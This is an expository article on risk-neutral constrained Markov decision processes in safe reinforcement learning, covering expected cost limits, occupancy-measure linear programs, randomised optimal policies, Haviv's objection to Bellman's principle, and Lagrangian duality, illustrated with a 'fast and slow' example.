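# Risk-neutral constrained Markov decision processes and expected cost limits in safe reinforcement learning

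## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty, in which a decision maker tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping one or more kinds of cost under fixed limits. In the usual, risk-neutral version, only the averages of reward and cost matter. The limit applies to the expected total cost, meaning the average over all possible runs, so any single run may end far above it. Operations researchers developed the model from the 1960s onwards for problems such as replacing worn machines. It is now a standard starting point in safe reinforcement learning, where a program learns a task by trial and error and also has to meet a safety requirement. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) review seven ways to formulate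 such a requirement and count the limit on expected total cost among the most popular.

### States, actions and expected return

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost limit to an ordinary Markov decision process, which works as follows. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the environment is in a *state* s, which describes everything that matters for what happens next, such as a robot's position and speed or the wear on a machine. The decision maker, called the *agent* in reinforcement learning, chooses an *action* a and receives a numerical *reward* r(s,a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property that gives the model its name. A starting distribution μ gives the probability that a run begins in each state.

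A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may use the whole history of the run and may involve chance. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A *deterministic* policy is a stationary policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

Rewards collected over an endless run can add up to infinity, which makes policies hard to compare. The usual remedy is to *discount* them by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. A reward of 1 at every step then totals 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Equivalently, we can leave the rewards undiscounted and suppose that the run stops after each step with probability 1−γ. The expected total is the same, and the run lasts ten steps on average when γ = 0.9.

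The discounted total still varies from run to run. The *expected return* of a policy is its average:

J_R(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The expectation E averages over the starting state drawn from μ, the policy's choice of action at each step if it randomises, and the state each action leads to. Solving an ordinary Markov decision process means finding a policy with the highest J_R. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, a retrospective on linear programming for these models, recalls the classical result that there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Once a cost limit is added, the optimal policy may have to randomise, and different starting states may require different policies.

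### The cost and the limit

The constrained problem adds a second number for each state and action, the cost c(s,a), and a limit d. The expected cumulative cost J_C(π) has the same form as J_R(π), with c in place of r:

J_C(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The problem in full is then:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the constraint is *feasible*, and a solution is a feasible policy with the highest expected reward among feasible policies. If the limit is tight enough, there may be no feasible policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* stresses in its definition that the maximisation runs over all policies, including those that use the full history and those that randomise.

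Notation differs a good deal between works, but the differences don't change the mathematics. The blog post writes every constraint as a second reward that must reach a threshold, V(r_i) ≥ θ_i, which becomes the form above after a change of sign. Wachi and colleagues write the limit as ξ. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a capital C for the cost function and a small c for the limit. Operations researchers often leave out the reward and minimise one expected cost while limiting another. *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* lists that as "Version 1" of several constrained problems.

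The formulation is *risk-neutral* because it uses only the expected values of the random total reward and cost, just as a risk-neutral gambler is indifferent between a certain 4 and a bet worth 4 on average. Suppose the limit d in the constraint J_C(π) ≤ d is 4. Under one policy, every run has a total cost of 4. Under another, 99 runs in 100 have no cost and the remaining one has a cost of 400. Both policies have J_C = 4, so both are feasible, and if their expected rewards are also equal, the formulation gives no reason to prefer either. McCarthy and colleagues call the standard objective "inherently risk-neutral" because low costs offset rare and catastrophically high ones in the average. The reward is averaged in the same way, though people worry about that less. Limits on the spread of the cost, or on its worst outcomes, define different problems.

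### A running example: fast and slow

A minimal example has one state and two actions, "fast" and "slow". These could represent a delivery robot hurrying, with some wear or danger at each step, or taking its time. "Fast" gives a reward of 2 and has a cost of 1, while "slow" gives a reward of 1 and has no cost. Both actions lead back to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and the cost limit d is 4.

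The agent has only two deterministic policies. Always going fast earns 2 × 10 = 20 in expected reward but incurs 1 × 10 = 10 in expected cost, well over the limit of 4. Always going slow earns 1 × 10 = 10 in expected reward at no cost, so it is feasible, but it seems to give up reward by leaving the whole allowance unused. Finding the best feasible policy takes linear programming.

Whether a policy satisfies the constraint depends on the starting distribution. Kallenberg notes that in general no single policy is optimal for every starting state once there are constraints, so the problem has to fix the starting distribution in advance. Suppose that six runs in ten began instead in a second state, where the agent can only wait, with no reward and no cost. The always-fast policy would then have an expected cost of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. It would satisfy the limit because the zero-cost runs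 lower the average, even though its expected cost from the original state would still be 10.

The other property comes from discounting. An agent that goes slow for nine steps and fast forever after has expected cost 10 × 0.9⁹, about 3.9, so this policy is feasible too, even though it incurs cost at every step from the tenth on. A discounted limit restricts near-term costs more tightly than distant ones, which suits money better than injuries.

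### Other horizons and several costs

The discounted version is the most common in reinforcement learning, but the same idea works with other ways of combining rewards and costs over time. Wachi and colleagues use episodes of fixed finite length and allow different discount factors for reward and cost. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* treats undiscounted totals that accumulate until the process enters a set of terminal states, for example when a message traveling through a network reaches its destination. Kallenberg concentrates on the long-run average per step, which is the limit of the expected total over the first T steps divided by T, as T grows without bound.

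| Version | Quantity under the limit | Always-fast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | expected sum of γ^t c(s_t,a_t) over all steps | 10 |
| Finite horizon (ten steps, no discount) | expected sum of c(s_t,a_t) over the ten steps | 10 |
| Total until a terminal state | expected sum of c(s_t,a_t) until the process ends | infinite, since the example never ends |
| Long-run average | expected cost per step as the run grows longer | 1 per step |

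To carry a discounted limit over to a rate one multiplies it by 1−γ, so that d = 4 corresponds to 0.4 per step. The two versions agree about always-fast, which breaks the limit either way. They disagree about the agent that goes slow for nine steps and fast thereafter: its long-run average cost is 1 per step, well over 0.4, because nine early steps make no difference to an endless average. The long-run average has the opposite blind spot. A single accident that costs 1,000 in the third step adds 1,000/T to the average after T steps, and this shrinks to nothing. A limit on the long-run average therefore gives no protection against harms that happen only once. (A discounted limit would catch that accident, since 1,000 × 0.9² is 810.)

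The definition extends directly to several costs. With m cost functions c₁, …, c_m and limits d₁, …, d_m, a feasible policy must keep the expected value of each cost within its own limit. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* poses the discounted problem in this form. The same form also covers lower bounds. For instance, requiring expected throughput to be at least 50 is equivalent to setting a limit of −50 on a cost equal to minus the throughput. Limits can conflict, so that each can be met on its own but no policy meets them all.

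Safety requirements often concern places or conditions more than quantities. For example, a robot should stay out of the stairwell, or a reactor should stay below a certain temperature. An *indicator cost* expresses such a requirement in the form above. Let c(s,a) be 1 when s belongs to a set of unsafe states and 0 otherwise. J_C(π) is then the expected discounted number of steps spent in unsafe states. With γ = 0.9, J_C(π) is 10 for a process that is always in unsafe states, so a limit of 0.5 means that unsafe states may take up at most 5 per cent of discounted time, on average over runs. Wachi and colleagues list this constraint separately, as one suited to robots in hazardous settings such as disaster sites, but mathematically it is the expected cost limit with a particular choice of c.

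The indicator measures time spent in unsafe states, which is not always what people mean by "unsafe". Ten runs with one unsafe step each count about as much as one run with ten unsafe steps. If entering an unsafe state ends the run, however, the undiscounted total can only be 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, so a limit on the average is also a limit on that probability.

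### Where the formulation came from

Some of the earliest constrained problems were of this kind. Derman (1963), in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, considered equipment that an operator inspects periodically and may replace. The operator wants to maximize the expected time between replacements, subject to upper bounds on the probability that a replacement happens from certain undesirable states, such as a breakdown. Each cycle ends in exactly one replacement, so the probability that it ends in an undesirable state equals the expected number of such endings per cycle. Derman's bounds are therefore expected cost limits with indicator costs. Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, studied a similar problem with a bound on the probability of failure in service.

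Richard Bellman systematically studied dynamic programming, which finds good decisions by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. According to Kallenberg, D'Epenoux, De Ghellinck and Manne each published a linear-programming formulation of Markov decision processes in 1960, the first for discounted rewards and the other two for long-run averages. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknowns under linear constraints, and adding another constraint is easy. Derman and Klein (1965) pointed out in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* that problems with many side constraints are awkward for dynamic programming but manageable as linear programs. Kallenberg treats a chapter of Derman's 1970 textbook as the starting point for the study of constrained problems in general. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov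 Decision Processes* (1999), gives a unified treatment of a single controller who minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others.

By then telecommunications had become a major source of examples. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe a transmitter that should send each message with as little delay as possible. More power makes a successful transmission more likely, so without a constraint the transmitter should always send at full power. Limits on average and peak power make the problem nontrivial. A peak limit simply removes some actions, so only the average limit, which leaves every action available but restricts how often the transmitter can use high power, requires a CMDP. Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted the same structure. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, studied learning problems with two expected returns, one of them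 under an inequality constraint.

### Why keep cost apart from reward

A constraint is practical because the person who specifies the problem often knows a limit on cost but not the exchange rate needed to subtract cost from reward and maximise the difference instead. In *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, the operator knows that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement, but has no precise figure for either. The paper therefore bounds the average hazard and maximises the expected time between replacements. In other applications, the limit is already given. Altman, in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, explains that a user of an Asynchronous Transfer Mode network (a type of network built to carry voice, video and data together) could contract for set bounds on lost data, delay and throughput. Kallenberg mentions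 an inventory manager who wants low total costs with a bound on shortages.

Some researchers doubt that the separation is needed. The blog post discusses the *reward hypothesis* of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which holds that all goals and purposes can be adequately described as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. A CMDP goes against a narrow reading of that hypothesis. According to the post, the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives, as when a government tries to slow an epidemic while keeping the economy going. That doesn't make several objectives necessary, as the replacement paper illustrates. After solving the problem with a bound on hazard, it works backwards to the range of cost figures for which an ordinary cost-minimiser would have chosen the same policy, and judges the two approaches essentially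 equivalent in that range. Setting a limit therefore implies a cost figure too, though whoever sets the limit usually doesn't examine it.

The argument from convenience is strongest when someone outside the model supplies the cost limit and wants to control an average. Both conditions were true of the network contracts, at least for loss rates, because a video call sends so many small packets that the share lost is close to what the customer experiences. Neither is clearly true of a household robot. Its designer has to make up an acceptable expected number of collisions because nobody supplies one, and a person in the robot's way is exposed to a single run rather than the average of many.

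## What the linear program shows about optimal policies

The best policy under a cost limit can be found by solving a linear program, although the candidates include every rule for choosing actions, even those that use the whole history of the run. Expected reward and expected cost depend on a policy only through how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, and these frequencies satisfy a short list of linear equations. The linear program therefore searches over frequencies instead of policies. Its geometry explains most of the odd features of optimal policies under a cost limit.

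### Counting discounted visits

The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s:

x(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

A visit at step t counts for γ^t, so earlier visits count more. Over all states and actions, x sums to 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Some texts, including *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* and the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), multiply x by 1−γ to make it a probability distribution. The cost limit must then become (1−γ)d, a step the lecture notes omit.

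Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, since the agent can only act in states it has reached. Add up x(s,a) over the actions available in s. The sum is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and each visit is either the start of the run or an arrival from another step. Starts contribute μ(s). For an arrival at step t+1, the agent must have been in some state s′ at step t, taken some action a′ and landed in s, which happens with probability Pr(s_t = s′, a_t = a′) P(s|s′,a′). The arrival has weight γ^(t+1), so summing over t gives γ x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′). For every state s, therefore,

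Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′).

These are the *flow equations*. They resemble the equations for water in a network of pipes, where the amount passing through a junction equals the amount entering it, but here a share 1−γ leaks away at every step.

The expected totals follow directly. Each discounted visit to (s,a) brings a reward of r(s,a) and a cost of c(s,a), so

J_R(π) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a) and J_C(π) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) c(s,a).

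Both are linear in x: the rewards and costs are fixed numbers, and the unknowns appear only to the first power. With finitely many states and actions, the whole problem becomes:

maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) over x ≥ 0, subject to the flow equations and Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d.

This program has one variable for each state-action pair, one equation for each state and one inequality for each cost limit. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in time that grows polynomially with their size, but the program becomes too large to solve when each state includes a camera image. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) extends the approach to countably many states, such as the possible lengths of a queue, and gives finite approximations whose optimal values converge to the true optimal value.

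### Reading a policy off the solution

A solution x is a table of frequencies, and the agent needs a rule for acting. The rule is to take each action in proportion to its share of the visits:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_{a′} x(s,a′)

The policy can choose any action in a state it never visits. It is stationary because it depends only on the current state. This raises the question of whether a policy with memory could do better.

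It can't, in the discounted problem. Take any policy at all, however elaborate its use of history, and compute its occupancy measure x. The derivation of the flow equations never assumed that the policy was stationary, so x satisfies them. Now form the stationary policy π′ from x by the rule above. Write x(s) for the original policy's discounted visits to s and y(s) for those of π′. Both satisfy the same equations,

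x(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} x(s′) P′(s|s′),

where P′(s|s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π′. Subtracting one set from the other, the difference z = x − y satisfies z(s) = γ Σ_{s′} z(s′) P′(s|s′). The probabilities out of each state sum to 1, so the total size of z, Σ|z(s)|, is at most γ times itself. As γ is less than 1, z must be zero. The two policies visit every state equally often and take every action equally often, so they have the same expected reward and the same expected cost.

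The argument also works for any non-negative x that solves the flow equations, even if x was not derived from a policy. Every x the program allows therefore corresponds to some stationary policy.

The stationary copy reproduces only the averages. Two policies with the same occupancy measure can differ greatly in how their costs vary from run to run, as some cases in the running example show.

### Solving the fast and slow example

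With a single state, the only flow equation is x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 + 0.9 (x(fast) + x(slow)), so the two unknowns sum to 10. Expected reward is 2x(fast) + x(slow), and expected cost is x(fast), which can be at most 4. Moving one unit from slow to fast adds one unit of reward and one unit of cost, so the optimal solution uses the full limit, with x(fast) = 4 and x(slow) = 6. Its expected reward is 2 × 4 + 6 = 14. Dividing by 10 gives a policy that goes fast with probability 0.4 at every step. The only feasible policy that is both deterministic and stationary always goes slow and earns 10.

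The agent doesn't need to randomize here if its policy can depend on the time step. Suppose it goes fast whenever the discounted cost of doing so fits within what remains of the limit. Numbering the steps from 0, it goes fast at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, at a cost of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. Steps 4 and 5 would each cost more than the remaining 0.561, so it goes slow. Step 6 costs 0.531 and fits. The next steps that fit are 34 and 61, and the pattern continues indefinitely, with the remainder shrinking towards zero. This deterministic policy has a total cost of exactly 4 and earns 14. The same method works for any limit between 0 and 10, because later steps together can always use up whatever is left. In this one-state example, that holds whenever γ is at least 1/2.

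*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, describes an optimal policy that may randomise and vary with time early in the run but is stationary and deterministic from some step onward. In the example, the agent can go fast for four steps, go fast at the fifth with probability 0.855, and go slow at every later step, so it randomises only once, whereas the stationary policy randomises at every step.

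All of these policies have x(fast) = 4 and x(slow) = 6. A fourth policy has the same values: the agent tosses a coin once at the start and sticks to one speed.

| Policy | Coin tosses | Discounted cost of a single run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.4 at every step | one per step | varies around 4, with standard deviation about 1.1 |
| Always fast with probability 0.4, otherwise always slow | one, at the start | 10 or 0 |
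| Fast for four steps, fast with probability 0.855 at the fifth, then slow | one, at the fifth step | 4.10 or 3.44 |
| The timetable | none | 4 |

The policies earn the same expected reward and satisfy the same expected cost limit, so the linear program does not distinguish between them. Anyone who wants to avoid a run with a cost of 10 has to specify that outside the linear program.

### How much randomness an optimal policy needs

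The single coin in the example reflects a general result. Feinberg and Shwartz proved that if a problem with M constraints has a feasible policy, then it has an optimal stationary policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. With one cost limit, the agent acts deterministically everywhere except perhaps in one state, where it chooses at random between two actions. With three limits, there could be three such states, or one state with a random choice among four actions. Their proof covers countably many states and infinite action sets, but for a finite problem the linear program shows why the result holds.

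The values of x that satisfy the flow equations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear function over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may reach it elsewhere too. At a corner, the number of unknowns that differ from zero is at most the number of equations and limits. Suppose that the agent visits k states. The flow equations for the other states drop out, which leaves k equations and M limits, so at most k + M entries of x are positive. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, because the agent has to do something there. At most M entries remain for second and third choices. (A limit that the policy satisfies with room to spare doesn't count, so a generous limit leads to no randomising.)

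*Linear Programming Methods* describes the same fact geometrically. Without cost limits, the corners of the polytope correspond exactly to the deterministic stationary policies, which is why an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic solution. A cost limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners where it crosses the old edges. In the fast and slow example, the polytope is a line segment from always-slow to always-fast, and the limit cuts it at (4, 6). The optimum is at that point, four tenths of the way from slow to fast.

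Another way to randomize is to pick one deterministic policy at random at the start of the run and follow it throughout. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) shows that, under mild conditions, a problem with M constraints on undiscounted totals has an optimal solution that mixes at most M + 1 deterministic stationary policies. The result covers processes that can end in an absorbing state with no further cost. This includes discounted problems if discounting is treated as a chance of stopping at each step. The second row of the table is a mixture of this kind, and it has by far the widest spread of costs.

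Randomisation is unnecessary in some models where no single state ever has positive probability, as when the state includes a continuous quantity with random variation. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, call such models *atomless*. They show that if the process ends quickly enough under every policy, deterministic stationary policies achieve every combination of expected totals that any policy can. In the running example, suppose the robot has a temperature sensor whose last decimals are pure noise, fresh at every step. The robot could go fast whenever those decimals fall in a range that occurs 40 per cent of the time. This policy is a fixed function of the state, but the robot's speed still varies randomly with the sensor noise, so the policy may not satisfy a designer who objects to randomness on principle.

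Without discounting, stationary policies don't always suffice. Suppose that a worker earns 1 and incurs a cost of 1 for every step spent in a certain room, may leave at any step but can never return, and faces a limit of 0.5 on the expected long-run average cost. A stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability will eventually leave, so its long-run average reward and cost are both 0. A policy that never leaves averages 1 for both, which exceeds the cost limit. No stationary policy achieves anything in between, but the worker can get an expected average of 0.5 by tossing a fair coin once, remembering the result, and either leaving or staying forever accordingly. Processes like this one, with separate parts that the agent can't move freely between, are called *multichain*. For them, *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* reports that an optimal policy will in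 general be randomised and nonstationary, and gives an algorithm to compute one.

Many safety tasks have this structure because reaching the goal and falling into the hazard are both irreversible. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) formulates reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region, with a required level of safety, as a multichain constrained long-run average problem. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) studies the related problem of reaching a set of states under a constraint. Whenever that problem is feasible, it derives an optimal policy that is a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies. An agent following such a mixture has to remember which of the two policies it drew.

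### Why the starting point matters

Without constraints, a single deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which a constraint destroys this property. In the left state, the agent can stay, with zero reward and zero cost, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, so runs that start there allow runs that start in the left state to incur more cost. The limit on expected cost is 0. The post sets γ = 0 to simplify the arithmetic, so only the first step counts.

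Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability that the agent, finding itself there, stays. The expected reward is β(1−p) + (1−β). The expected cost is β(1−p) − (1−β), which must not exceed 0. The agent wants p as small as possible, and for β above one half the smallest feasible value is

p = (2β − 1)/β.

If half the runs begin on the left (β = 0.5), the agent there always moves. It stays with probability 1/3 at β = 0.6 and 3/4 at β = 0.8, and if every run begins on the left (β = 1), it never moves. The left state is the same in all four cases, and the agent's behavior there changes only because the share of runs that begin elsewhere changes.

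Always staying is optimal from the left state, and the right state offers no choice, so this deterministic policy is optimal from each starting state separately. But at β = 0.8 it earns 0.2, while the randomised policy earns 0.4. A policy can therefore be optimal from each starting state and still perform poorly when the starting state is random. The loss from using only deterministic policies can be as large as possible. When β is just above one half, the best feasible policy earns nearly 1, close to the unconstrained optimum, while the only feasible deterministic policy earns about 0.5, the least any policy can earn.

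### Deterministic policies and mixed discount factors

Designers may still want a deterministic policy. The post points out that if chance determines what each customer of a website sees, or how a car drives, people will ask who is accountable and how to explain the outcome. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs* (2021) adds that stationary deterministic policies take little computation to run. But requiring such a policy makes the problem *NP-hard*. A fast method that solved every case would also solve a large family of well-known problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

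One of those puzzles is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a traveller on a network of one-way roads can visit every town exactly once and return to the start. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) showed that the problem is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy under constraints. The blog post gives a version of this result for the simpler question of whether any deterministic policy is feasible.

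Turn each town into a state and each road out of it into an action that leads with certainty to the next town. A deterministic policy then picks one road out of every town. Choose a home town, let every run begin there, and count 1 each time the agent leaves home and 0 otherwise. If the policy brings the agent home every m steps, the discounted count is

1 + γ^m + γ^(2m) + … = 1/(1 − γ^m),

and if the agent never comes home the count is 1. With γ = 1/2 and four towns, a loop of two gives 1.333, a loop of three gives 1.143, a full tour of four gives 1.067, and never returning gives 1. Each length of loop has its own number. Now impose two limits, one from above and one from below, that together force the count to equal 1/(1 − γ^N), where N is the number of towns. Only a loop of length N satisfies them. Such a loop can't pass through any town twice, since a deterministic policy would leave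 it by the same road both times and circle for ever without reaching home. So a feasible deterministic policy exists exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

The problem is hard because the agent must pick one road per town. If it may randomise, it could reach an average of 1.067 by mixing short loops with trips that never return, even if there is no full tour. A linear program finds such a mixture quickly if one exists.

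In this construction, deciding whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is hard only with two limits. With a single limit, one can minimise the expected cost as an ordinary Markov decision process, which has a deterministic solution, and check whether the minimum is within the limit. Finding the *best* deterministic policy, however, is hard even with a single limit. If the agent maximises its count subject only to the upper limit, shorter loops exceed that limit, so the best value is above 1 only if a full tour exists.

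A second hardness result concerns problems in which different totals have different discount factors, for example when money is discounted faster than injuries. According to the post, Feinberg proved that checking feasibility is NP-hard for problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have distinct discount factors. This result holds for stationary policies even when they may randomise. Each discount factor weights early and late visits differently, so each has its own occupancy measure, and all these measures must come from the same policy. This requires x₁(s,a)/x₁(s) = x₂(s,a)/x₂(s) in every state, which can't be a constraint in a linear program because it equates ratios of unknowns.

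Stationary policies may also no longer be optimal when costs and rewards are discounted at different rates. In the fast and slow example, rewards are still discounted at 0.9, but costs are now discounted at 0.5 and the limit is 1. Going fast with probability p at every step has an expected cost of 2p, so the best stationary policy has p = 0.5 and earns 15. A policy that can depend on the time step can go slow once and then fast forever, which costs 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 and earns 1 + 18 = 19. It earns more because waiting a step to go fast reduces the discounted cost by a larger proportion than the discounted reward. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if a problem of this kind has a feasible policy, some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onward, and before that step the number of actions added by randomising is at most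 the number of constraints.

Different discount factors are easier to handle in fixed-length episodes, the setting in which Wachi and colleagues allow them. If the policy can depend on the time step, one can track frequencies separately for each step and then apply any weights to them, so the program stays linear.

### Haviv's objection

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's *principle of optimality*, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from the state the agent has reached, whatever happened earlier. The principle can fail in constrained problems. Haviv objected to expected cost limits for this reason in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), where he constructed a problem whose only optimal policy violates the principle.

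Suppose a fair coin flip sends the agent into one of two branches. In one, it can only wait, with no reward and no cost. In the other, it faces the fast and slow choice. The limit on expected cost is d = 4. Since half of the runs cost nothing, the runs in the working branch may cost 8 on average, and the optimal policy there is to go fast with probability 0.8. Once the coin has landed on the working side, the agent's expected cost is therefore 8, twice the limit. If the run had started in that state with the same limit, the optimal policy would have been to go fast with probability 0.4. The extra cost is allowed only because the waiting branch costs nothing, even though the agent already knows it isn't in that branch.

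In Haviv's own example, the interference instead makes the agent too cautious. The long-run share of time spent in "bad" states may not exceed 0.125. With probability one half, the process enters a part with no decisions, where the bad share is 0.2. Otherwise it arrives at a state y, where the agent chooses between action a, with a reward of 10 per step, and action b, with a reward of 20 per step and a bad share of 0.1. If the process started at y, the agent would choose b, which is within the limit. When the process starts from the beginning, the agent can't choose b, because the overall share would be (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. So at y it must take the lower-reward action to compensate for time in bad states in a branch the process did not enter.

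Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different problem. The limit was set on the plan as a whole, and the other branches have already used part of it. If the agent reaches a branch with probability q, and the average cost elsewhere is k, then the limit that applies inside the branch is

(d − (1−q)k)/q.

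For the coin flip this gives (4 − 0)/0.5 = 8. For Haviv's example it gives (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, which rules out b. With this adjusted limit, a form of Bellman's principle holds again at every state the agent can reach.

An agent that replans at every step needs this adjustment to stay within its limit. Suppose it starts with the policy from the table that goes fast for four steps and slow after the fifth. If it recomputes this plan at every step with a fresh limit of 4, it is always at the first of the four fast steps, so it goes fast forever, at a total cost of 10. With the adjustment, the remaining limit after one fast step is (4 − 1)/0.9, or about 3.33, measured from the new starting point.

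Chong and colleagues suspect that their reply wouldn't satisfy Haviv, and they give an example that strengthens his case. A person limits the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If the person doesn't win the lottery, the prudent choice leads to a share of 0.2. If the person does win, which has a small probability ε, they can save the money or squander it. The formula gives a limit of 0.2 + 0.1/ε after a win. If ε is 0.01, the limit is 10.2, which restricts nothing because a share of time can't exceed 1. The optimal plan is to squander the winnings if that is more enjoyable, because a win is so unlikely that ruin after it hardly affects the average. If the rare event is a machine fault instead of a lottery win, the constraint likewise allows almost any behaviour after the fault.

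Haviv restored the principle by requiring the limit to hold along every run, with probability one. As Chong and colleagues note, his example then has no feasible policy, since half of the runs have a bad share of 0.2 whatever the agent does. They propose placing separate expected limits on the branches that a decision can affect, and none on the branch that it can't. The agent at y may then choose b, in agreement with the plan made at the start, but the overall bad share is now 0.15, which exceeds the original limit of 0.125. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) imposes a stricter requirement, a uniform feasibility condition on deterministic stationary policies. For the problems so defined, it obtains a recursive equation and a policy that is optimal at all states.

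Applying the limit separately in each branch lowers the reward. In the coin-flip example, the plan with a single overall limit earns 9 on average. Holding the working branch to a cost of 4 reduces this to 7, and allowing only deterministic stationary policies reduces it to 5. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on who bears the cost. A company that repairs its own robots can reasonably average the cost over idle and busy days, since it bears the cost on both, and the reply to Haviv is a complete answer for that company. People who work beside the robot on a busy day gain nothing from its idle days, so if the limit is there to protect them, it has to apply to the branch they are in.

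## Pricing the cost, and how hard the problem is to learn

A learning agent usually can't solve the linear program, because it doesn't know the transition probabilities and the table of states and actions is often too large to store. The common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise the result. With the best penalty, this method gives the exact optimal value of the constrained problem, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy. It doesn't always give the right policy, which affects how constrained learning algorithms behave and what their guarantees cover.

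### From a limit to a price

The *Lagrangian* moves the constraint into the objective:

L(π,λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, or price. L(π,λ) subtracts λ for each unit by which a policy's expected cost exceeds d, and adds λ for each unit by which it falls below d. Because expected reward and expected cost are both sums over steps, L(π,λ) equals the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) − λc(s,a), plus the constant λd. For a fixed λ, maximising L therefore means solving an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, and we can try any standard algorithm on it.

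The function g(λ) is the maximum of L over all policies. A feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least its expected reward. Every price λ therefore gives an upper bound g(λ) on the best feasible reward. The *dual problem* is to find the price with the lowest bound, and the *duality gap* is the difference between that bound and the best feasible reward. The dual problem has one unknown per limit, however many states there are, and it is convex because g is a maximum of affine functions of λ.

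In the fast and slow example, where the limit is 4, the bounds are as follows.

| Price λ | Net reward of fast | Net reward of slow | Best policy at this price | Its expected cost | Bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | always fast | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | always fast | 10 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | any policy | 0 to 10 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | always slow | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | always slow | 0 | 18 |

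The lowest bound is 14, the same value that the linear program found, so the duality gap is zero.

### Why the gap is zero

Zero duality gaps are typical of convex problems, but this problem isn't convex in the policy, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies can earn less than the average of their rewards. For example, if a robot earns 1 only when it opens two doors in a row, always opening doors earns 1 and never opening them earns 0, but opening each door with probability 1/2 earns an expected 1/4 rather than 1/2.

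Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) nevertheless proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit. Their proof considers v(d), the highest expected reward under limit d. Take the optimal policies for two limits. If an agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them, its expected reward and cost are the averages of theirs, and some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. So v at the midpoint of the two limits is at least the average of its values at those limits. The same argument works for biased coins, so v is concave.

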